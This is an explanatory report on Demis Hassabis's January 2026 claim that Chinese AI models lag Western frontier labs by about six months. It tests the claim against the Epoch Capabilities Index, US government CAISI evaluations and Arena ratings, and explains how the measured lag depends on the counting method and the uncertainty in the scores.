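# Demis Hassabis's January 2026 estimate that Chinese AI models trail Western frontier labs by months

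## What did Hassabis say about Chinese AI in January 2026?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, estimated that the best Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) models trailed the best Western ones by about six months. He also said that Chinese companies had been catching up and had not yet invented something new, and that the West had overreacted to the Chinese company DeepSeek a year earlier. He made these remarks in interviews with CNBC, Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

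Hassabis is a British AI researcher who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, combined it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that the merger would speed up the work and make it safer. Hassabis ran the combined lab, which builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products.

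### Models, compute and the frontier

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train a language model such as Gemini, developers run trillions of words through it, have it predict each next token (a word or piece of one), and adjust the parameters slightly each time to improve its predictions. Later training rewards useful answers and correct solutions to problems.

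Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Doing that many in a few months takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and US export controls stop it from selling its most advanced products to China.

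The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. A frontier lab is a company, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose newest models are at or near that level. Researchers usually judge capability by comparing models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in real software.

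Western frontier labs mostly sell access to their best models and keep the parameters, also called weights, secret, while Chinese labs more often publish theirs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. In July 2026, Moonshot presented one such model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, as the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

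Five Chinese developers matter most for judging what Hassabis said:

- DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It came close to the American models of the time at a much lower reported cost, and share prices of US technology companies fell sharply.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, has a team that makes the Qwen models.
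- Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. It is a start-up with Alibaba among its backers, as Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, notes.
- Zhipu, which now goes by the name Z.ai, is a Beijing start-up that makes the GLM models.
- ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. In January 2026 its strongest models were not open-weight.

The ranking of these labs changes quickly. By mid-2026, the American researcher Nathan Lambert ranked Moonshot and Zhipu, nearly tied, as the makers of the world's best open-weight models. He had visited several of the labs that April and gave this ranking in an interview in Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026).

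### The three interviews

Hassabis's first remarks came out on Friday 16 January, in the opening episode of The Tech Download, a CNBC podcast. In *Demis Hassabis*, CNBC describes the episode as a conversation about Google DeepMind and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. The hosts, Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach, met him in London. Gülen (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*, gives the longest written account of the passage on China. Hassabis said that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected a year or two earlier: "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point."

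Hassabis said Chinese labs had shown that they could get very close to the frontier, but he questioned whether they could produce "something new, like a new transformer". "I don't think that's been shown yet," he said. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly all language models still use it. Hassabis attributed the lack of a Chinese equivalent to "mindset" more than to any technical barrier, and added that inventing something was about 100 times harder than copying it.

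Four days later, on 20 January, he spoke to Emily Chang of Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chang recalled that DeepSeek had seemed "cataclysmic" for the West a year earlier and asked whether his opinion of Chinese competition had changed. "Not really," he answered. He called the reaction "a massive overreaction", though he said the model was impressive. He had been saying much the same since February 2025, when he called DeepSeek "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" (Fortune, 2025). In Davos he also named ByteDance as the most capable of the Chinese companies and estimated the gap: "maybe only six months behind, not one or two years behind the frontier".

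He also told Chang that some of the claims about how little compute DeepSeek had used were exaggerated. He said the company had relied on Western models and trained on the outputs of some of them, so its work was not "de novo". He repeated that Chinese companies were increasingly good at reaching the frontier but had yet to go past it. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an independent summary of the conversation, records the same figure and two reservations.

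He told the Financial Times during the same days that the gap was "six months or so". His consistency across the interviews shows that the number was not a slip, but it is still one person's estimate rather than three pieces of evidence.

He made a similar case to Mike Allen of Axios. Teamday's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarises him as saying that Western labs lead by months, and that their competitors follow fast but have not shown algorithmic innovation at the frontier.

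### Errors in the retelling

Several articles misreported these remarks. Telecomlive's *‘China is moving incredibly fast’* places them in Davos on 15 January, before the meeting there had opened. PickAI's *DeepMind CEO on the AI Race* gives his estimate as "6 to 12 months", but he did not use that range in any of the three interviews, and he explicitly rejected its upper end when he told Bloomberg "not one or two years".

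Some coverage made a subtler mistake, confusing how far behind Chinese models are with how soon they could catch up. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) took him to be suggesting that the gap would close in a matter of months. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* also opens with the prospect of China reaching the frontier within a few months, although it quotes him correctly further down. If both sides improve at the same pace, the follower can stay six months behind indefinitely.

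The story also came to include other people's forecasts. Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson whom Gülen quotes alongside Hassabis, predicted that the gap would widen again because American companies have more and better chips. In the passages that Gülen and Neowin quote, Hassabis doesn't predict whether the gap will widen or narrow. TechCentral.ie also reports that he singled out Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu for praise, but in Gülen's fuller account those names appear in the reporter's background material. Hassabis did single out one company, ByteDance, when speaking to Bloomberg.

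### Four separate claims

The remarks contain four claims, and they can be true or false independently of one another.

The size of the gap is the most testable part of Hassabis's estimate. Taken literally, six months means the best Chinese models of January 2026 were about as capable as the best Western models of July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Anyone with benchmark scores for both groups can roughly check that comparison.

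When Hassabis says that a company is behind the frontier, he means the frontier of performance, but when he says that it has not innovated beyond the frontier, he means the limit of known methods. A Chinese lab could therefore release the highest-scoring model in the world using only familiar techniques, and he could still say that it had invented nothing. A lab could also publish an important new method while its own models lagged because it lacked compute. His example, the transformer, sets a very high bar, because few ideas from any country since 2017 have mattered as much. His conclusion might be different with a lower bar, such as a new training method that Western labs then adopt.

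Whether people overreacted to R1 depends on what they concluded from it. Hassabis accepted that the model was good but objected to the belief that DeepSeek had built it from scratch with very little compute. Judging that belief requires evidence about DeepSeek's costs and the source of its training data.

His view of chips is the least clear. He told CNBC that mindset, more than technical limits, explained why China had produced no breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. That doesn't explain why Chinese models trail by six months rather than two. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the podcast, concludes that he did not regard export controls as the main bottleneck for Chinese AI, but it doesn't quote him saying so. His comment to Bloomberg points somewhat the other way, because if DeepSeek needed more compute than the headlines suggested, R1 is weaker evidence that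 a lab can do without good chips.

### What the estimate leaves open

When Hassabis gave Bloomberg the six-month figure, he didn't cite a benchmark or say which models he was comparing. He gave the figure right after praising ByteDance, so "they" most naturally means the leading Chinese companies, not Chinese models in general. Many comparisons between the two countries rely on Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders can test freely, but checking his estimate that way would leave out ByteDance, the company he ranked first.

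He did not say which abilities he had in mind either. In the same interview he described current AI as "jagged", very good at some things and poor at others. If that is right, the size of the gap depends on the ability. A Chinese model might match the frontier in competition mathematics but trail by a year on long software projects. "Six months" would then be an average across abilities, with weights Hassabis did not give.

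It is also unclear whether he was comparing released models or the ones inside the labs. Suppose a Western lab finishes a model in March and releases it in June, and a Chinese lab releases its equal in December. The public would see a gap of six months, while an executive who had been using the Western model since March would see a gap of nine. Hassabis could see Google's unreleased models but presumably not ByteDance's, so if he was judging partly from inside knowledge, his estimate would tend to overstate how far behind the Chinese labs were.

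### His position as a competitor

Few people were better placed than Hassabis to know what it takes to build a frontier model, but he was also describing his competitors. Google sells access to Gemini, while several Chinese labs give away models that can do much of the same work. As Chang pointed out to him, Google was also a major investor in Anthropic, another frontier lab.

Google's interests could bias the six-month estimate either way. A long lead makes Google look good and reassures its customers, while a short one strengthens the case for heavy spending and light regulation of American companies. The claim about innovation more clearly favours Google. Hassabis described DeepMind to CNBC as a "modern day Bell Labs", after the American telephone company's laboratory whose researchers won several Nobel Prizes, and told Bloomberg that Google and DeepMind had between them invented about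 90% of the breakthroughs the modern industry relies on. If invention is what matters and catching up counts for little, Google comes out ahead almost by definition. His dismissal of the R1 panic also suited the company, since the panic rested on the idea that a small budget could achieve what Google and its rivals were spending enormous sums on. These interests don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

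### Later statements and his change of role

Hassabis discussed Chinese AI again in April 2026 but gave no figure for the gap. At a public discussion reported by Fortune (2026), he said that Google was only one of several leading labs, "and there's China as well, and the Chinese labs". The same month, he predicted on Harry Stebbings's podcast 20VC (transcript at Versolexis) that labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years, because the industry had nearly exhausted its last set of ideas. Combined with his doubts about Chinese invention, that prediction would imply a widening gap, though this is an inference and not his own estimate.

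Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would become chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over its operations and the development of Gemini. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the "big picture" as AGI approached. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported the move alongside delayed models and prominent departures, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. In January, two months after Gemini 3 came out, Hassabis had told Bloomberg that Google's models were back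 to the state of the art, so he was comparing the Chinese labs partly with his own.

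## What does it mean for a model to be months behind?

If one model scores 60% on a benchmark and another scores 75%, those two scores alone don't show whether the weaker model is three months or two years behind. Estimating the lag requires a record of how scores have risen over time, and there is more than one reasonable way to use that record. For the week of Hassabis's estimate, a single index gives a lag of between four and nine months, depending on the method.

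### Three ways to count the months

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level, measured from the leader's first release that beat the follower's current score. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which can only be forecast until the follower gets there. Another method is to divide the gap in scores by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. If the leader is 7 points ahead and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the gap is half a year.

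Suppose the leader is *g* points ahead today. If it has been gaining *r* points a year, it was at the follower's present level *g*/*r* years ago, which is the backward-looking lag. If the follower gains *s* points a year from now on, it will reach the leader's present level in *g*/*s* years, which is the forward-looking lag. A third estimate divides the gap by the frontier's average yearly rise, *a*, giving *g*/*a*. The three estimates match only if *r*, *s* and *a* are equal, meaning that both sides improve steadily at the same rate.

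If the leader has always gained 14 points a year, the same 7-point gap is a backward-looking lag of six months. A follower that also gains 14 points a year needs six months to reach the leader's present level. One that gains 7 points a year needs a year, and one that gains 21 needs four months.

A lab's best score jumps on the day it releases a better model, then stays flat until the next one. Until the follower releases a better model, its backward-looking lag grows by a month every month. A single release can then cut that lag in half.

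Hassabis's phrase "six months behind the frontier" most naturally refers to the backward-looking lag. Someone who wants to know how long a new American capability will stay exclusive needs the forward-looking lag instead.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

All three methods need a scale that stays useful for years, and single benchmarks rarely stay useful that long. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so their scores can't show that o3 is better. A very hard test can't distinguish two weak models either, because both score zero.

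Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the basic formula:

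expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. The expected score is 50% when C equals D.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model rated 140 should score 25% and a model rated 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it is of little use far above or below that level, while WeirdML works over a wider range.

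Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect the other two tests. The original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no information about release dates or training compute, yet the frontier's estimated capability still rose roughly in a straight line over time. Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers were co-authors, so the index is not wholly independent of the company Hassabis ran, although the formula treats every developer alike.

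The search alone can't fix the size of a point or the position of zero. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. These two values have no error bars, and every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

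A score such as 145 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. That horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

The current version of the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It uses Bayesian statistics to give each model a range of plausible scores instead of a single best guess. The published score is the average of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The January 2026 scores came from an earlier version, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calls "frequentist", but it used the same formula and two anchors.

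The index could also be wrong in ways the intervals don't cover. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case the index would understate the gap between open and closed models. Since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, it would probably understate China's lag too.

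The spacing of points on the ECI scale is a problem for only one of the three methods, dividing a score gap by a yearly rise. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions dictate the spacing, as they do with IQ. If that's right, the division is risky because the same real improvement might count for more points in one part of the scale than in another. The backward-looking and forward-looking lags depend only on which model scored higher and when, so stretching part of the scale would not change them.

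### Seven months on average since 2023

In January 2026 Epoch AI published a comparison of US and Chinese models on the index. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ran from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match it.

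Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score that day and counting back to the last day when the leading US model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

The four-month minimum doesn't quite fit that description. DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.33, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1, at 142.28, had passed that level only on 17 December, so the rule gives a gap of about one month. Four months is instead how long China took to match a particular US model. R1 came four months after o1-mini (136.44), the US leader until o1 arrived. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking (145.26), released in July 2025, beat the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.03) exactly four months after its release. The two counts differ because a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two US models, and counting from the one it has beaten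 gives a longer lag than counting from the one still ahead of it.

Hassabis's six-month estimate described the gap during one week in January. The average is close to that figure but covers three years, including more than a year in which no Chinese model had matched GPT-4.

### The gap on 16 January 2026

On the day CNBC published its interview, the best US model in Epoch AI's table was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.99. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was 8.7 points behind at 145.28. If every 5 points doubles the length of task a model can handle, Gemini 3 Pro should have managed tasks about three times as long as Qwen3-Max could.

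Converting those points into months requires a rate of improvement. Epoch AI later found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and June 2026. Models without reasoning training had improved by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8.7 points is about 7.5 months.

The backward-looking lag was longer, at exactly nine months. The first US model to beat 145.28 was o3, which scored 146.76 and came out on 16 April 2025. The two answers differ because the US frontier had recently been rising more slowly than its long-run average. It gained those 8.7 points in nine months, a rate of under 12 a year.

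Nobody could calculate the forward-looking lag in January, but later scores make it possible. Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together, so new results can change the scores of older models. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the best US model available on 16 January, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was now the best Chinese model. The earlier table had given GPT-5.2 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.2 a single score.

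| | January 2026 scores | September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best US model on 16 January | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.99 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 |
| Best Chinese model on 16 January | Qwen3-Max, 145.28 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.47 |
| Score gap | 8.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Gap at 14 points a year | 7.5 months | 7.4 months |
| Backward-looking lag | 9 months, to o3 | 9 months, to o3 |
| Forward-looking lag | not yet known | 6 months, to Kimi K3 |

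Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model in the table to pass GPT-5.2 Pro. It scored 157.33 and was released on 16 July 2026, exactly six months after the CNBC interview. If the target is instead Gemini 3 Pro, as the January scores would suggest, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max reached its score on 19 May, four months after the interview. The forward-looking lag was shorter than the others because the best Chinese score rose by almost 11 points in the six months after the interview, much faster than the frontier's usual pace.

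So the method that best fits Hassabis's wording gives nine months, and the method that gives exactly six months measures something he probably wasn't talking about. We can also check his claim directly by comparing the best Chinese model of January 2026 with the best US model six months before he spoke, which was o3-pro, at 148.75. The Chinese model scored about 3.5 points lower, which is three months of progress at the usual rate.

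Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg a week before a Chinese release cut the backward-looking lag from nine months to less than six. Between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, the best Chinese score had risen by only 0.02 points, from Qwen3-235B-Thinking to Qwen3-Max, while the best US score kept rising. Moonshot then released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. It reached 148.22 on the September scores, a level the US had first passed with GPT-5 in August 2025.

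Averages in points and in months can also imply different gaps. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January at four months and at 8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Epoch AI's tables also contain no score for any model from ByteDance, the Chinese lab Hassabis ranks highest. If ByteDance's best model in January was stronger than Qwen3-Max, the real lag was shorter than the table suggests.

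### How wide are the error bars?

Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max in January ran from 139.81 to 153.20, which is too wide to give a precise lag. At the bottom of that range, the gap to Gemini 3 Pro is 14.2 points, or a year, and the first US model ahead of Qwen3-Max is o1, from 13 months earlier. At the top, the gap is less than one point, or under a month, and the first US model ahead is Gemini 3 Pro, then two months old. By either measure, a lag of six months is within the range, but so is one of three months or eleven.

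That overstates how little the data can tell us, because Qwen3-Max was an unusually uncertain case. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same, 145.05, with an interval only about 4 points wide, from 142.80 to 146.99. Using it as the Chinese leader gives:

- 6.0 to 9.6 months, if the gap to Gemini 3 Pro is divided by 14 points a year
- about 7 to 10 months for the backward-looking lag

Three more Chinese models scored within 0.7 points of Qwen3-Max. The index is unlikely to have badly underrated all five, though their scores could share an error, for instance if the benchmarks miss something Chinese models are good at.

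The top score in a group of noisy scores also tends to belong to a model that got lucky. Qwen3-Max seems to have been lucky. In the September scores, it had dropped to 143.82, behind five other Chinese models released by mid-January. Gemini 3 Pro also fell by about a point.

The US scores are uncertain too. Gemini 3 Pro's interval ran from 151.50 to 159.37, so even with Qwen3-Max fixed at 145.28, the gap could be from 5 to 12 months at the usual rate. The backward-looking lag doesn't use Gemini 3 Pro's score, but it depends on o3 having been better than Qwen3-Max. That is not certain, because o3's interval, 144.48 to 148.80, extends slightly below Qwen3-Max's score. If o3 was slightly worse, the first US model ahead was the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 146.18, and the lag was seven months instead of nine.

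Using data up to late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly rise in scores at 0.55 units on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Converting through the two anchor models gives about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16. At those rates, an 8.7-point gap amounts to between 6.5 and almost 10 months.

These figures suggest a lag of seven to nine months on the day Hassabis gave his estimate, though the better-measured models are consistent with a lag as short as six. His "about six months" was a little generous to the Chinese labs on this index, but the index isn't precise enough to show that he was wrong.

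### Released models and internal models

Every figure so far comes from released models, and the gap between the labs' best internal models may be larger or smaller.

Release dates show the lag accurately if American and Chinese labs wait equally long to release finished models, even though both sides have better models in private. If American labs hold a finished model for four months and Chinese labs hold theirs for one, the Chinese labs are three months further behind than release dates suggest.

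The estimated lag can change by months depending on whether it is counted from a model's publication or its release. Epoch AI's table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Counting from the earlier date makes the backward-looking lag in January 2026 almost 13 months instead of nine. That is an upper estimate, because OpenAI may have improved the model before releasing it. The two dates are only 19 days apart for Qwen3-Max and identical for most of the leading Chinese open-weight models. But neither date shows when a lab finished training, so a Chinese lab could also have kept a model to itself for months before announcing it.

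American labs may have more reason to wait before releasing a finished model. A company that is ahead loses less by delaying, and it may want the time for safety testing or to find enough chips to serve its customers. A follower has more to gain from showing quickly that it has caught up. But a snapshot of released models can also miss strong Chinese ones. Moonshot must have had Kimi K2.5 largely finished on 16 January, since it released the model 11 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic were in much the same position, with GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both due on 5 February.

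Some models never enter the public comparison. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, records that Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but the September 2026 scores include no Mythos model. According to the same notes, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders therefore can't use Anthropic's scores to measure how far its internal models are ahead of Chinese ones, and there is no similar public record of what the Chinese labs hold back.

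## Why do some tests show eight months and others near parity?

In spring 2026, published estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed ranged from about two months to about eight, and Stanford's annual AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed". Some of the disagreement comes from how the months were counted. The US government's testing centre and Epoch AI counted them differently, although both placed the best Chinese model they had tested at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. The choice of tests explains much of the rest.

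### The US government's first two evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. The announcement did not estimate the lag in months.

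CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out on 6 November, and published the scores in December. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. How far Kimi trailed GPT-5 depended heavily on the subject:

- On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.
- On SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, Kimi was ahead, with 93.1% against 91.8%.
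- On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix bugs in real software, Kimi scored 56.2% and GPT-5 scored 63.0%.
- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking came out, yet Opus 4 scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified and on both of CAISI's hacking tests. When Hassabis gave his estimate in January, Opus 4 was almost eight months old. Unless another Chinese model had passed it on these tests by then, Chinese models were more than six months behind on this kind of work, where a model uses tools over many steps.

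### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. This was the first of the three evaluations to give a lag in months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning their tasks are not public. One is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other is a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside companies may have seen.

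| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
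| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All domains | CAISI's overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics and ahead of Opus 4.6, but all three score so close to full marks that the tests can hardly separate them. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points in hacking, program rewriting and abstract puzzles.

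CAISI combined the results using a simpler variant of Epoch AI's method that gives all tasks the same slope. On its rating scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time.

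The rating depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, so a single puzzle test counts for about as much as three mathematics tests combined. A rating based only on competition mathematics would show almost no lag, while one based only on hacking would show a longer lag.

DeepSeek itself gave a shorter estimate, putting V4 Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models in a passage of its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The company found V4 Pro better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's scores as showing that V4 matched models only two months old, a stronger claim than DeepSeek made. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reported the company's range and added "though we think it feels further".

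The shortest figure comes from the Intelligence Index, a composite of about ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is only 2.2 months older, on that index. Published estimates of V4 Pro's lag are therefore roughly two months, three to six months, and eight months.

### What "effectively closed" means on the Arena

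Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* based its statement about the US and China on the Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

The ratings work like those in chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by the group that started the site, describes the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

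chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

Arena has since switched to the Bradley–Terry model, a related statistical method, but rating differences still predict win rates in the same way. With a 39-point difference, voters who pick a winner should prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's about 56% of the time.

Stanford HAI also expressed the lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage has no clear meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the formula would predict the same votes, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. *Polyrating* (2024), a paper on rating systems for language models, lists this "shift-invariance" as a limitation of those systems.

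Votes on everyday requests understate differences in ability, so a 56% win rate can look close to parity when the gap is larger. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led the best open-weight model, the small Vicuna-13B, by 174 points. By the same formula, voters would still have preferred Vicuna's answer more than a quarter of the time. Many requests are easy enough for both models, so votes on them reveal little about what else the stronger model can do.

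The Arena's ratings can also be converted into months. The leading American model had 1,405 points in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap that Stanford HAI called "effectively closed" is about five months of progress, close to the six months Hassabis gave, though this is a rough calculation from two dates. The Arena is also useful for checking his estimate because it covers ByteDance, which he considered the strongest Chinese company and which Epoch AI's tables leave out.

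Developers can influence the ratings, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best score. Stanford HAI repeats that criticism in the same chapter and adds that training on Arena-style conversations can raise a model's score without making it more capable in general.

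### Why Epoch AI found four months

The four-month average that Epoch AI published in May 2026 comes from a study by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that compared open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. But the best open-weight model in their table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was also the best Chinese model in April, so the two comparisons are nearly equivalent for that month. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not yet have a score.

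For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test significance, they drew many random samples from the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. They counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

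That rule favors the trailing model, because a model with only a one-in-twenty chance of being better counts as level. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for the same models rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6 shows how far the choice of rule can move the result. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.60, just above GPT-5. Its lag on the day of its release could be any of these:

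| Counting from the release of | Score | Release date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a former leader that it beat | 150.00 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, a later leader slightly ahead of it | 153.45 | 18 November 2025 | 5.1 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leader five points ahead of it | 156.63 | 19 February 2026 | 2.0 months |

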